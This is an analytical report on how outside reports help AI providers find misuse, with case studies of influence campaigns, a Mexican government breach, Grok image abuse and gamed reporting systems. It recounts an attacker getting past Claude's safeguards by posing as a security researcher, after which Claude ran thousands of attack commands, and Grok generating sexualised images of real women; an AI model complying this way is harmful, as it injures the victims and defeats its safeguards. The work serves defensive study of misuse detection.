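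Across all its work, NCMEC received 21.2 million reports from companies and 170,193 from the public, or 0.8% of the total. About 5,700 of the public's reports came directly from victims, who may know the offender's name. A company may send a file with no usable location. Among companies that sent at least 100 reports, NCMEC lists 12 whose reports mostly lacked the information needed to locate the offence. Four are AI businesses: Amazon AI Services, Character Technologies, Invoke and xAI. NCMEC saw significant improvements from Amazon and xAI in early 2026.

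People outside a company can also recognise AI-made material that the company has not labelled. Between 2023 and 2025, NCMEC's staff identified more than 158,000 images and videos in the reports as AI-generated, while the companies that sent the reports had marked just over 11,000. Many of those companies probably had no access to the model that made the material, so they may have had no better evidence than NCMEC did.

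### The figures that are missing

Even a count of bans by source could overstate what outside reports contribute if it included every account that outsiders had reported. Suppose a provider bans 10,000 accounts for misuse. Outsiders had reported 600 of them, but internal monitoring had already flagged 450 of those. The count would attribute 6% of the bans to outsiders, although they alerted the provider to only 1.5%.

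A provider could settle most of this with four figures, none of which OpenAI or Anthropic publishes:

- the number of accounts banned for misuse, without those banned over regions or other account rules, divided by whether an outsider or the company found them first;
- the number of accounts that both found independently, which a capture-recapture estimate of undetected misuse would require;
- the number of outside reports that the provider confirmed, disproved or could not trace to an account;
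- the share of bans overturned on appeal, separately for those that began with an outside report and those that began with internal monitoring.

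## Cases: AI misuse that outsiders found, missed or misjudged

OpenAI and Anthropic have described some of the operations they shut down and, less often, how they learned of them. Security firms, researchers and journalists have described other operations. These cases show what outsiders were able to see, but not how often outsiders find misuse.

### Pictures that anyone could count

In early 2026, people on X could watch others misuse Grok. Users tagged Grok's account under a photograph of a woman and asked it to undress her, and it posted the result as a reply. The woman, or anyone else reading the thread, could see the request, the picture, the name of the user who had asked for it, and which company's model had made it.

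Women had been complaining in public for about two weeks when X announced in mid-January that it had stopped the Grok account from editing pictures of real people to show them in revealing clothes. Outsiders could also check whether the change had worked. Fontana and colleagues' sample, which began on 19 February, still contained sexualised pictures of real people. The sample does not show how many such requests xAI had blocked, because the researchers examined only conversations in which Grok had produced a picture.

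### Chat logs left online

After an attacker broke into Mexican government networks, researchers at the security firm Gambit discovered that the attacker's conversations with Claude were accessible online, according to Expert Insights' *Solo Hacker Used Claude and ChatGPT to Steal 195 Million Mexican Government*. Outsiders almost never get this kind of evidence. Investigators can often recover the commands that ran on a victim's computers, but they can rarely tell from a command whether a person or a model wrote it. In this case they could tell from the conversations, which also showed that the attacker had got past Claude's safeguards by presenting the requests as legitimate security research.

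Claims Journal (2026) reports that Claude at first warned the user about malicious intent, but then complied and ran thousands of commands on government networks. An Anthropic representative said the company had investigated Gambit's findings, disrupted the activity and banned the accounts. This suggests that the accounts were still open when Gambit contacted Anthropic, in which case Anthropic's monitoring had either missed them or not yet led to a ban.

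VPN Central's *AI-assisted breach hit nine Mexican government agencies, report says* dates the intrusion from late December 2025 to mid-February 2026. Anthropic had confirmed the bans by 25 February, so they came at most about two months after the attack began. In that time the attacker reached some 195 million taxpayer records. Gambit's report probably came too late to prevent most of the theft, even if Anthropic acted on it within hours.

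Gambit could also see more than either AI company could alone. The attacker used both Claude and OpenAI's GPT-4.1, and Gambit recovered material from both, while Anthropic's logs would have covered only Claude's part in the work. But Gambit's discovery depended on the attacker's carelessness. If the conversations had been private, Gambit might have found the intrusion without learning which AI companies to tell.

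### Three tips about influence campaigns

Anthropic first identified a network running a covert campaign to sway public opinion in the Central African Republic after a tip from investigators at INPACT and All Eyes on Wagner, who study the Russian mercenary group Wagner. They had found that Wagner created and funded a local station, Radio Lengo Songo. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a Russian-speaking user in Bangui, the capital, who had Claude write pro-Russian material for the station and remove the usual signs of AI writing. Most of the material read like the work of a local journalist. The investigators' reporting also independently confirmed the identities of the people involved.

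Anthropic's logs then showed that the user had also asked Claude for employment contracts that required loyalty to Russia, a scoring system to help decide which staff to fire, and forged government documents. No one could have learned of these requests by listening.

OpenAI began a similar investigation after a lead from Meta, according to OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026). Facebook pages posed as news outlets in South Africa, Ghana, Kenya and Angola, but Facebook's page information showed that some of the pages' administrators were in Russia and Ukraine. Related articles appeared on African news websites under the name of Manuel Godsin, supposedly a scholar with a doctorate from the University of Bergen. OpenAI found 53 articles with his byline but no credible evidence that he existed.

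OpenAI matched some of the articles to ChatGPT's output. In one case, someone deleted the dashes from ChatGPT's text before a Ghanaian website published it, which garbled a sentence.

In the third case, OpenAI told Anthropic about users who had returned to its platform after earlier bans. Anthropic then looked for suspicious activity in Kenya and found an account that was producing political posts in batches of exactly 50, with instructions to make them look spontaneous. The posts reached nobody outside a network of fake accounts and local influencers, so journalists and victims had little reason to notice the campaign, but OpenAI had seen related behaviour in its own records.

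In all three cases, the tip came before the provider's investigation. Automated systems may have flagged individual requests earlier, but neither provider mentions this. Neither gives the date of the tip or the ban, so the cases don't show how quickly a provider acts on a good tip. The tips they acted on came from specialist investigators and two large technology companies, and neither provider credits any of them to a member of the public.

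Outsiders apparently missed another campaign that was just as visible. Anthropic traced about 70 fake news websites to LKM Company, a French advertising agency that seems to have sold political influence to paying clients. On 11 September 2025, the sites published almost identical articles about Congo and Rwanda within three minutes of one another. They also shared hosting, so a researcher who compared them could have connected them without seeing any prompts. Yet Anthropic says its own investigations found the account, which it banned in December or later. The network had published at least 8,913 articles, but most attracted few readers, which left few people who might have reported them.

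### Progress reports that only the provider could read

Some people use a chatbot to run a campaign but not to write anything the public will see. In mid-October 2025, a ChatGPT user linked to Chinese law enforcement asked for help planning a campaign to discredit Sanae Takaichi, the Japanese politician who soon became prime minister. ChatGPT refused. About two weeks later, the same user asked it to polish a progress report, which showed that the campaign had gone ahead without ChatGPT's help.

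OpenAI searched for a hashtag mentioned in the progress report and found small numbers of matching posts on X, Pixiv (an art site) and Blogspot (a blogging service). The posts do not appear to have come from OpenAI's models. If a researcher had sent them to OpenAI first, a search for matching output would have found nothing, even though a ChatGPT user was reporting on the campaign.

Outsiders had already seen parts of the wider operation. In 2023, Voice of America reported that fake obituaries and gravestone photographs for the dissident Jie Lijian, who was alive, were spreading online. The ChatGPT user later attributed this hoax to the same police programme. Only OpenAI could see a participant link the hoax to the campaign against Takaichi and to many others. OpenAI names no outside source for its discovery of the account.

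The operators of a Russian operation in Latin America mainly used ChatGPT to write reports to an unknown superior, and in most cases OpenAI did not see them use it to make campaign content (Bot Mutiny, *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations*, 2026). They ran a research centre whose local staff apparently did not know they were working for Russians. Much of what the centre published was the staff's original research, not AI-generated text (Antoniuk, *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*, 2026). Even an employee who grew suspicious would have had no reason to contact an AI company. The operators' reports nevertheless exposed campaigns that nobody had publicly attributed to Russia (Huo, *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns*, 2026).

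A provider can't assume that such reports are true, because people exaggerate to their superiors. The Chinese user claimed that fake complaints and harassment had driven dissidents offline, but several of the accounts named as targets were still active when OpenAI checked. OpenAI could confirm some claims only by finding the posts, and confirming others would require evidence that social networks hold. Anthropic also relies on public research and other companies' data to learn what happened after content left Claude. Providers therefore need information from outsiders even about campaigns they discover themselves.

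### PromptLock: a prototype mistaken for a criminal's tool

In August 2025, the Slovak security firm ESET announced that it had found the first known AI-powered ransomware, which it named PromptLock. Ransomware encrypts a victim's files so that the attacker can demand payment to unlock them. The program, which ESET had found on VirusTotal, contained prompts for an AI model that wrote the malicious code while the program ran.

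About a week later, ESET added that academic researchers had contacted it about a prototype that closely resembled PromptLock. The program had no victims. A team at New York University's engineering school had built it to study whether such an attack was possible and had uploaded it to VirusTotal during testing.

ESET had correctly described how PromptLock worked. It had also warned from the start that the program looked like a proof of concept or unfinished work, and that ESET had not seen it used in a real attack. Many headlines left out these warnings. The mistake was to treat code that could do harm as enough evidence that somebody was trying to do harm.

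The best evidence for settling the matter sooner would have been a note inside the file with the university's name and a contact address. The researchers could have added one in a minute, but a criminal could copy such a note, so ESET would still have needed to write to the university. VirusTotal could also have passed a question to whoever uploaded the file, and ESET could have asked researchers who work on AI and malware whether they recognised it before publicly calling it ransomware.

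The Bitcoin address in the program's prompts appeared to belong to Satoshi Nakamoto, the unidentified creator of Bitcoin. This suggested that the program was not built for real extortion, since an extortionist would be unlikely to send ransom payments to an address that somebody else controlled. The lack of victims was weaker evidence, because new malware has no victims until somebody uses it.

PromptLock used OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, but OpenAI could not have learned from its logs who made the program. Anyone can download that model and run it on their own computer, so OpenAI had no account to examine. If the program had instead contained a key to a commercial service, the provider could have looked up the account and perhaps seen that it belonged to a university. It might also have banned the researchers if it had trusted the headlines.

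### Three outside leads in 51 published cases

According to Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence*, the company's investigators find misuse through its detection tools, its enforcement team, intelligence partners and open sources. At least two of these can bring in information from outside. AI companies' threat reports give a rough idea of how often such information starts a published case.

The table counts the cases in two long reports, one from Anthropic in September 2026 and one from OpenAI in February 2026. Anthropic's report covers operations it disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. The last column counts only cases in which the company explicitly says an outsider's lead or tip prompted its investigation.

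| Kind of misuse | Anthropic's cases | OpenAI's cases | Cases that credit an outside lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Influence campaigns | 9 | 4 | 3 |
| Surveillance and related spying | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Copying a model's abilities without permission | 7 | 0 | 0 |
| Cyberattacks | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| Conventional weapons | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| Biological research | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Scams | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| Suspicious approaches to US officials and analysts | 0 | 1 | 0 |
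| Total | 44 | 7 | 3 |

Outsiders therefore get credit in three of 51 cases (6%): the campaigns in the Central African Republic and Kenya and the one that Meta reported. Among influence campaigns alone, they get credit in three of 13 (23%).

The second figure is more informative, because the section on influence campaigns is the only one in which Anthropic promises to explain how it found each case. Anthropic also credits internal investigations in four of the six weapons cases, but for surveillance it mostly says only that it identified the activity. Some zeros in the table may therefore mean that Anthropic did not name a source.

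The count leaves out five campaigns described in three shorter OpenAI publications, *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026), *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) and *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*. If outsiders had prompted all five, the share would rise to eight of 56, or 14%.

A larger problem is that the companies choose which cases to publish. Anthropic describes its selection as "the most notable and novel threat activity". A company may leave out a case because an investigation is still open, or a source at the source's request. It also has a commercial reason to publish cases that make its monitoring look good. The 51 cases are therefore not a representative sample of misuse, or even of bans, and 6% is not an estimate of recall.

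The Mexican intrusion shows how much the choice of cases can affect the figures. It is not among the 44 cases, although Anthropic banned the accounts during the period its September report covers. An outsider had brought the intrusion to Anthropic's attention, so including it would raise the number of Anthropic's cyberattack cases reported by outsiders from none of six to one of seven.

Larger datasets can also obscure which cases began with an outside lead. Anthropic analysed 832 accounts it had banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026, and said it had identified them through automated safeguards and investigations by its Threat Intelligence team. If the accounts from the Mexican intrusion are among them, Gambit's discovery counts as one of Anthropic's own investigations.

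The count also depends on what qualifies as a lead. One of OpenAI's cases concerned fraudsters who posed as lawyers and offered to recover money lost in earlier scams. The FBI had issued a public alert about this scam in August 2025, as had at least one law firm that the fraudsters impersonated. OpenAI mentions the alerts but does not say whether they helped it find the accounts. Anthropic banned a surveillance company's account in June 2026 and noted that its findings matched a 2023 investigation by the journalism network Forbidden Stories. The table counts neither case, although outsiders had exposed the activity before the provider described it.

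The selection also hides outsiders' failures. A victim who reported the wrong company, or whose report nobody could trace, is unlikely to appear in a threat report. Security firms publicise the attackers they catch but not their unsuccessful searches, and misuse that neither group noticed isn't listed anywhere.

### What leaves no trace outside the provider

All three credited leads concerned influence campaigns, which must publish content to work. People who use AI to build weapons or spy on others have strong reasons to avoid publishing their work.

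Governments, United Nations panels and other investigators have traditionally pieced together secret weapons programmes from recovered hardware and public sources. Anthropic saw one while its members were still writing the software. A group in northern Yemen used Claude to work on guided weapons and test-fired a rocket, apparently without success. Within hours, it asked Claude what had gone wrong. Anyone who saw the launch could not have known that an AI model had helped to prepare it. Anthropic found the group through its own investigations, but by then the group had built a simulation toolkit that it could use without Claude.

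People under surveillance may not know it, let alone know who wrote the software. A consultant in Mali used Claude to help build a system that could monitor about 25 million SIM cards for the state intelligence service. The system ran on the service's own computers with its own AI models, so banning the consultant's account allowed Anthropic to stop further help from Claude but not the surveillance. An accurate report from a victim would have had the same limited effect if it had arrived after the system was running.

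Scams are different because the victims take part in the conversation, but each sees very little of the operation. A Chinese app studio ran more than 20 dating apps on which Claude played over 4,700 invented people. In two weeks of April 2026, these personas talked with at least 25,000 users. The studio also put real workers in the same feed to make video calls, which reassured users who had doubts. Its software tracked which users had begun to suspect they were talking to a bot.

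Those suspicious users were the most likely to complain, but the apps did not disclose that the words came from Claude, so they would probably have written to the app store instead. The fraud was also hard for Anthropic to detect, because each conversation looked like ordinary role-play with an AI companion and the fraud became clear only from the wider operation. Anthropic does not explain how it first noticed the apps. It later acted as a third-party reporter itself, passing information to Apple, Google and the other AI companies whose models the studio had used.

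A provider's logs can also link misuse to the wrong party, because requests made with a stolen API key appear under the business that owns the key. One attacker used a stolen key for about three weeks, and another ran a month-long campaign using only stolen keys. The business may be the first to notice, because it can see charges for requests it never made. Unlike most victims, it knows which provider to contact and can identify the account.

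Sometimes the provider has no record of the conversation. Some business services offer zero data retention, which means nobody stores the prompts and answers after the model has responded. A platform for life scientists in countries where Anthropic does not offer Claude used such a service to hide the scientists' work. Anthropic discovered the platform in May 2026 after an automated filter blocked a request for help with a grant application about making a virus more dangerous. It banned the accounts, but the operator was back within days. If a laboratory colleague later reported one of the platform's users, Anthropic might have no stored conversation to check the report against.

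## How reporting systems are gamed and what limits it

The mistakes in the samples of copyright notices mostly looked like careless software or honest misunderstandings, but some people have knowingly filed false reports to silence critics and hurt competitors. A provider that has kept no record of a conversation may be unable to tell a true report about it from an invented one. Large numbers of worthless reports have also exhausted reviewers, even when nobody intended it.

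### Copies with false dates

Mike Burgersburg wrote a blog criticising cryptocurrencies. A company called UNFT News copied his articles to its own website under false dates, which made him look like the plagiarist. After several copyright complaints, his entire blog disappeared from the newsletter service Substack, according to the law student Andrew Masson. Masson cites a Lumen article about an organised campaign of more than 30,000 notices.

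This method exploits the obvious way to check a copyright complaint, which is to confirm that the text on the two pages matches and then see which page has the earlier date. The text does match, and the liar chose the date on one of the pages. The reviewer could look for a date that neither side controls, such as when a web archive first saved each page, but this takes longer, and a small blog may not be in any archive.

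Some firms sell clients the technique of filing false notices based on backdated copies. Tax Policy Associates' *The invisible campaign to censor the internet* (2024) describes a search of Lumen for an unusual phrase from one false notice. The search found 180 notices with identical text, all from fake companies with "Media Corporation" in their names. Journalists had already exposed a Spanish company, Eliminalia, that used backdated copies on a large scale.

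These are counts of notices, so they don't show how many pages were removed. The repeated wording made the notices easy to find, and any service can run the same search on the complaints it receives. Repeated wording is probably a weaker clue now, because an AI model can word every notice differently.

### Mass reporting on Facebook

Mass reporting means coordinating to file many reports against one target so that a service will act against it. In 2021, Meta, which owns Facebook, began removing networks that do this. *Meta's Adversarial Threat Report* (Gleicher, 2021) describes a network in Vietnam that falsely reported activists and other critics of the government. Its members mainly used real and duplicate accounts, and filed hundreds or even thousands of complaints against their targets.

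A network of about 2,800 accounts, groups and pages in Indonesia filed false reports of hate speech, terrorism and bullying, mostly against people in the country's Wahhabi Muslim community. Its members sometimes created a fake account in a real person's name and used it to report that person as an impostor (Nimmo, Agranovich and colleagues, *Quarterly Adversarial Threat Report*, 2022). Meta (2022) also removed a Russian network that repeatedly reported people in Ukraine and Russia for invented violations. Meta's *Q4 2022 Adversarial Threat Report* (2023) describes a network in Bolivia, linked to the government and its party, that combined false reports with fake accounts.

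Meta has good evidence that these networks existed, but neither Gleicher nor Nimmo and colleagues say how many targets wrongly lost an account. Viet Tan, a Vietnamese human rights group, got some decisions against it reversed. In Global Voices' *How Vietnam’s state trolls are undermining free speech and democracy* (2023), its advocacy director says that a few volunteers face several thousand paid trolls, and that the group relies on Facebook's human rights staff to undo decisions made by software.

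#### Suspensions and appeals under the DSA

Article 23 of the DSA provides for platforms to suspend people who keep submitting manifestly unfounded notices or complaints. In the DSA, complaints are appeals against a platform's decision.

Very large platforms reported 438 suspensions for unfounded notices and 1,654,304 for unfounded appeals for the second half of 2025, nearly 92% of them at YouTube, according to Maynard's totals in *DSA Appeals, By the Numbers*.

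The 438 suspensions don't show that false notices are rare. Many false reports probably allege only that somebody broke a platform's own rules, and such reports may not count as notices under the DSA. Platforms can also use their own policies to close accounts that were used to file false reports, as Meta did. It may be hard, too, to tell a deliberately false notice from a mistaken one.

The 1.65 million could include victims of mass reporting. If a network reports someone every week, that person may have to appeal every week, and a platform that wrongly rejects several of those appeals could then stop accepting more.

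Appeals correct many decisions. An outside appeal reduced over-removal in the laboratory game, and real platforms reversed their decisions in 39% of the 45.3 million complaints for which they disclosed an outcome in that half-year. Users took very few disputes to outside bodies but won 85.5% of the 7,770 that those bodies decided. Both percentages cover all kinds of moderation, so they don't measure how many of the original decisions followed a false report.

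Account suspensions are particularly difficult for outside bodies to review. Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report* (2026) reports that in the vast majority of these cases, platforms can't or won't supply the content the centre needs to decide independently. An outside review of a ban by an AI company would face the same problem, since the evidence would be in the company's logs.

An appeal also comes after the damage. A shop that gets its listing back in January has still lost its Christmas sales.

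### Takedowns of competing T-shirt shops

That happened to one of Google's advertisers. In November 2023, Google sued two men who appeared to be based in Vietnam and connected with websites selling printed T-shirts. Google's *Complaint* (2023) alleges that they used at least 65 accounts to send false copyright notices about more than 117,000 web addresses, many of them belonging to rival shops. Google suspected that their notices about another half a million addresses were also false.

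The men claimed to represent Amazon, Taylor Swift and, in a complaint about a shirt with the words "Pharmacy Technician", Elon Musk. They sometimes entered "TESTTT" or "this is funny game" as the company name. Google still removed a significant number of the pages they reported from its search results. Between August and December 2022, they targeted more than 35,000 pages belonging to one advertiser, which lost over $5 million in revenue. Google estimated its own loss from that attack at $2 million to $3 million.

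Anyone who read "this is funny game" would have been suspicious. But Google receives requests about more than 600 million addresses a year, which it checks using both staff and software. Having a person spend one minute on each address would take 10 million hours, a year's work for about 5,000 full-time employees. Google therefore often relies on the sender's signed statement that the claim is true.

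#### Liability for a false notice

Under section 512(f) of the DMCA, a US copyright law, anyone who "knowingly materially misrepresents" that material is infringing must pay for the resulting damage, including lawyers' fees. Google warns senders about this on its form and mentions a company that paid more than $100,000 after it targeted material protected by fair use. The two men used the form thousands of times despite this warning.

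The rule's wording makes it hard to use. The injured person must prove that the sender knew the claim was false. As the digital rights group EFF (2020) explains, courts ask whether the sender had a good-faith belief that the use was unauthorised, so someone who sincerely makes a foolish claim can escape liability. The damage must also result from a service relying on the false statement and removing something, so a service that spends a week investigating a false notice and then rejects it has no claim for its time.

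The sender may be anonymous, abroad or broke. Google could connect 65 Google accounts to two people, but a small shop could not have done this. A blogger who loses a few hundred dollars of income has little reason to sue, even with a chance of recovering the legal costs. EFF believes the law has not curbed abuse.

Google won by default because the men never appeared in court, so no one challenged its evidence. The court granted the judgment on 27 September 2024, according to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Google LLC v. Nguyen et al* (2024), about two years after the attack on the advertiser began. Google had asked for no money at that stage, according to TorrentFreak's *Google Requests Default Judgment Against DMCA Scammers*. TorrentFreak's *Google Wins Lawsuit Against Scammers Who ‘Weaponized’ DMCA Takedowns* reports that the court's order forbids the men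 to send false notices or open new Google accounts, but a US court may find it difficult to enforce this in Vietnam.

Section 512(f) covers only statements made under the DMCA's copyright procedure. Someone who falsely tells an AI company that a user is making malware would not be liable under it, though defamation law might apply.

### Floods of worthless reports

A report can do harm even if nobody believes it, because somebody has to read it. Automattic, which runs the blogging service WordPress.com, handled 838 unusable copyright notices from one monitoring firm, Enforcity, in the second half of 2025. Automattic's *Transparency Report Update* (2026) describes them as AI-generated notices about content that does not exist on its services. Enforcity kept sending notices even though Automattic repeatedly told the firm that it did not host the material. Automattic suspects that clients pay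 such firms per report, whether or not the report is correct.

The curl project, which makes a free data-transfer program with billions of installations, faced a much heavier flood of reports while it was paying rewards to people who found security flaws in the program. By early July 2025, only about 5% of that year's reports described genuine vulnerabilities, and each report took three or four people between 30 minutes and three hours apiece, according to CoClaw's summary of posts by curl's lead developer, Daniel Stenberg. At 1.5 to 12 person-hours per report, the seven-person security team would have spent roughly 30 to 230 hours on the 19 other reports it handled for every genuine vulnerability.

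Many of the bad reports were AI-written and looked convincing. In a talk, *High volume AI vulnerability reports* (2026), Stenberg examined one that described a crash in a function that did not exist and included fabricated output from a debugging session.

LWN, a news site about free software, describes several remedies the project tried. Stenberg added a question about AI use to the form. People answered honestly for three or four reports and then stopped admitting it. Bans failed because a banned reporter could open a new account the next day. Public shaming helped a little. At the end of January 2026, the project stopped paying rewards.

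Stenberg (2026) writes in *ignore the slop* that invented reports have almost disappeared since spring 2026. The end of the rewards may have helped, but better AI tools probably explain much of the change. *High-Quality Chaos* (Stenberg, 2026) reports that people from 27 other software projects had seen the same trend, and those projects are unlikely to have all just stopped paying rewards.

The workload did not fall, and by April curl was receiving reports at about twice the 2025 rate. Of these, 15% to 16% described real vulnerabilities, and many others described ordinary bugs. In one week of October it received about ten new reports a day, according to Stenberg (2026), in *[Daniel's week] October 24, 2026*. If each report took as long to handle as in 2025, ten would take between 15 and 120 hours, while seven people working eight-hour days have 56 hours a day between them.

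curl now asks people to report minor vulnerabilities in public, where volunteers can help to assess them, and keeps only serious ones private. In Stenberg (2026), in *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open*, the project accepts that this gives attackers slightly longer to exploit the minor ones. It also limits each contributor to two proposed code changes at a time. Neither measure filters out false reports, because false reports are no longer the main problem.

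The people who abused reporting at Automattic and curl seem to have wanted money, but someone who wanted to exhaust the staff could use the same method.

### How votes on PhishTank could be rigged

Some services let outsiders judge reports as well as send them. PhishTank is a public list of phishing sites, which imitate banks and other companies to steal passwords. Anyone can submit a suspicious address, and registered users vote on whether it is a phishing site. Moore and Clayton, in *Evaluating the Wisdom of Crowds in Assessing Phishing Websites*, studied about 200,000 submissions from February to September 2007. They found no proven case of vote-rigging but showed why it would be easy.

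PhishTank's users vote on whether reported websites are phishing sites, so a criminal could vote to clear her own site or try to discredit PhishTank by getting real banks' sites labelled as phishing. Honest voters mistakenly gave eBay's main website that label for a time. Of the 42 decisions that Moore and Clayton saw PhishTank reverse, 12 had been unanimous.

Agreement between voters was also weaker evidence than it appeared. Moore and Clayton identified 161 users who were in the minority or faced disagreement in most of their votes. These users had voted on the same submissions nearly ninety times more often than chance would predict. They could have been conspirators or one person with many accounts, but Moore and Clayton think it more likely that honest people made the same mistakes. A provider that treats thirty reports against one account as thirty independent pieces of evidence could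 therefore be wrong even if nobody is cheating.

#### Rate limits and track records

Limiting how many votes each user can cast would not work well at PhishTank, because the most useful users vote the most. Its 25 moderators cast 74% of the 881,511 votes. A cheater could also evade the limit by spreading votes over many accounts, much as the T-shirt sellers spread their notices over 65 accounts.

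PhishTank gives more weight to users with a good record. But 97% of submissions are real phishing sites, so a user can build an excellent record by agreeing with everything. A record is good evidence of reliability only if the user had to get difficult cases right. Duplicates made it even easier to build a good record. About 60% of submissions concerned sites run by a single gang, but PhishTank asked users to vote on every address separately, and they cast about 550,000 votes on that gang's sites. Grouping such duplicates would save work and give cheats fewer easy votes.

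Track records do predict accuracy among honest users, as the next table shows.

| Addresses the user submitted | Share that voters rejected |
|---|---|
| 1 | 44% |
| 2 to 10 | 30% |
| 11 to 100 | 17% |
| Most active group | 1.2% |

Even so, more than half of the addresses from people who submitted only one were correct. Moore and Clayton's figures imply that ignoring all these people would have avoided about 900 false reports and lost about 1,150 true ones.

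Excluding everyone with an error rate above 5% would have removed 44% of submitters and 8,433 valid reports. The rule is especially harsh on newcomers, since one mistake in fewer than 20 submissions puts them over the limit. The most active submitter made 578 mistakes, more than anyone else, but would have stayed because it had sent more than 90,000 addresses.

Moore and Clayton suggest letting only the moderators judge submissions while PhishTank is under attack. This is a sensible emergency measure, though the moderators disagree about what counts as phishing and about 1% of their own submissions failed the vote. Crowds are not always poor judges. In *Re-evaluating the Wisdom of Crowds in Assessing Web Security*, Chia and Knapskog (2012) found that Web of Trust, which also relies on users' ratings, identified more bad sites than three automated services did, although a few users did most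 of the rating there too.

### How someone could game an AI provider's channel

The possibilities below are inferences from the cases above, not documented attacks on AI companies.

**Invented transcripts.** A man who wants revenge on his former business partner could write a fake conversation in which the partner asks a chatbot for help with a fraud, then send it to the provider with the partner's email address. The fake could contain plenty of convincing detail. A screenshot is weak evidence because anyone can edit the text on a web page before taking one.

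Someone could put one company's logo on a picture that another company's model made, perhaps to embarrass the first company or mislead investigators. A victim who reports the picture would then repeat the false attribution in good faith, so her honesty and good record would not help the provider detect it.

A group that wants to close the account of a journalist or a rival developer could report it hundreds of times, hoping that software counts the reports and acts on the total. Some of these reports might even be accurate. For example, someone hostile who knows about a security researcher's work could truthfully report that she asked an AI system to analyse malware, but leave out that her employer had asked for the analysis. The provider would find the requests in its logs and might ban her.

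An attacker can hide true reports by flooding a provider with worthless ones. Suppose the provider's reviewers can read 100 reports a day, and 100 normally arrive, of which 20 are true. If someone adds 900 worthless reports and the reviewers choose at random, they will read about two of the 20 true ones that day. The attack works even if the reviewers believe none of the worthless reports, and a limit on reports per account won't help if each report comes from a different account. Software could group the worthless reports if they resemble one another, but it might put a real victim's report in the same group.

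### Checking a report against the logs

An AI company can often check a report against its own records, which Google could not do with a claim to own a T-shirt design. If a report includes a chatbot's supposed answer, the company can search its records for that answer. A match shows which account received it, when, and what request came before it. Because the company created these records itself, a false date on the reporter's copy would not affect them.

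Searching accounts for the reported text can also expose an attempt to frame someone. If a man generates a threatening letter and tells the company that his neighbour did it, the match will be in his own account. But if he generates it on her laptop or with her stolen access key, the match may be in hers. A short, ordinary answer may match hundreds of accounts, so the reporter needs to supply a long or unusual passage.

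A failed search is much weaker evidence than a match. The company may have deleted the log, the user may have edited the output, or the output may have come from another company's model or an open-weight one running on the user's own computer.

Bayes' rule gives the difference. Suppose that half of the reports that include a supposed output are true, and that 1% of invented outputs match a stored answer by coincidence. The table uses these hypothetical figures to compare a search that finds most genuine outputs with one that finds few.

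| | Search finds 80% of genuine outputs | Search finds 30% of genuine outputs |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that a report is true after a match | 99% | 97% |
| Chance that a report is true after no match | 17% | 41% |

In both columns, a match is convincing evidence that the output is genuine. But if the search finds only 30% of genuine outputs, a company that treated every failed search as proof of a lie would be wrong about four times in ten. Suspending the reporter would be especially unfair, because she can't know whether the user edited the output before sending it to her.

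Even a match proves only that the account produced the output, so a person still has to look at the context and may need to ask the user or the reporter for more information.

A false report could also lead staff to read an innocent user's private conversations when they check the logs. The company can reduce this risk by searching for the reported passage and opening the rest of the account only if it finds a match. It can't do this when the report describes a harm but includes no output.

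### What each measure costs honest reporters

Most of these defences make reporting slower or riskier for everyone, and people who only ever report once are the least prepared to handle the delay or risk. The next table applies the defences to the case of the woman who found a fake nude of herself on an image board.

| Measure | What it could cost her |
|---|---|
| Liability for false statements | She knows the picture is fake but not who made it, so a legal warning could scare her off |
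| Suspension of repeat abusers | She reports sixty pictures, the company can't trace them, and it counts sixty failures against her |
| Track records | She has never reported anything before, so her report waits behind those of regular senders |
| Rate limits | She has to choose which pictures to report first |
| Human review | She waits longer, and more strangers see the picture |
| Appeal by the accused | The man may get his account back, and may learn enough to guess that she reported him |
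| Log search | The company may reject her report because the man altered the picture |

Human review probably does the least harm to inexperienced reporters, because a person can understand an incomplete or badly worded complaint. It is practical when reports are few. Automattic's *EU Notices of Illegal Content* states that staff check every notice before deciding what to do, and one set of the company's figures lists only about 120 notices. Staff could not check Google's 600 million addresses this way.

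Longer forms are a common alternative, though platforms may not always intend them as a defence against abuse. HateAid counted 5 clicks to report a post as a breach of a platform's terms and at least 15 to report it as illegal (cited in EU DisinfoLab, 2026). EU DisinfoLab suspects that platforms want to discourage legal notices, since a valid one can make them liable. The European Commission has also preliminarily found that Facebook and Instagram impose unnecessary steps on people who report illegal content, according to the American Society of International Law.

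Reporters who finish a reporting form may be unable to follow up. HateAid's *Rights without Reach* (2025) found that some platforms gave incomplete feedback and no reference number. Someone who hears nothing may send the same report again, which makes her look more like a spammer.

Whether a stricter form is worth using depends on how many reports the reviewers can read. Suppose 1,000 reports arrive in a day, of which 100 are true. Requiring the exact prompt and a verified account filters out 90% of the false reports but also 60% of the true ones. The reviewers then receive 130 reports, 40 of them true, so the share of true reports rises from 10% to 31%.

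If the reviewers can read only 130 reports a day, the stricter form is an improvement, because a random 130 of the original 1,000 would include only about 13 true ones. If they can read all 1,000, the stricter form loses 60 true reports and saves only time. Reviewers who can read 400 reports a day would find 40 true ones with either form, so a provider with these numbers should use the stricter form only while it can read fewer than 400 of the 1,000. It could bring back the simpler form when a flood of reports ends.

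## Reporting systems designed for AI

Most reporting systems built for AI handle reports of flaws rather than misuse. Their designers have still worked on a problem that victims of misuse also face. People who notice something wrong often don't know whom to tell or what the recipient needs from them.

### A standard report and a coordination centre

*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*, a 2025 paper by 34 researchers, proposed a common system for reporting AI flaws. Flaws often transfer between models, so a phrase that gets one chatbot to ignore its safety rules may also work on others. But many researchers who find a flaw tell only one developer, or nobody, according to Longpre and Appel in *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting*. The other companies then leave the same flaw unfixed.

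The proposed standard report would identify the system, give the time, describe the flaw and how to reproduce it, and name the policy it violates. For harmful answers, researchers should also measure how often relevant prompts produce them, which helps a company decide what to fix first.

The paper also recommends legal protection for testers. Some companies' terms of service forbid reverse engineering or automatic data collection, which can deter people from testing a model. Under a "safe harbor", a company would promise not to take legal action against testers unless it had evidence that they broke its testing rules. Stanford HAI's *A Framework to Report AI's Flaws* (2025) says the researchers also want protection from punitive account bans.

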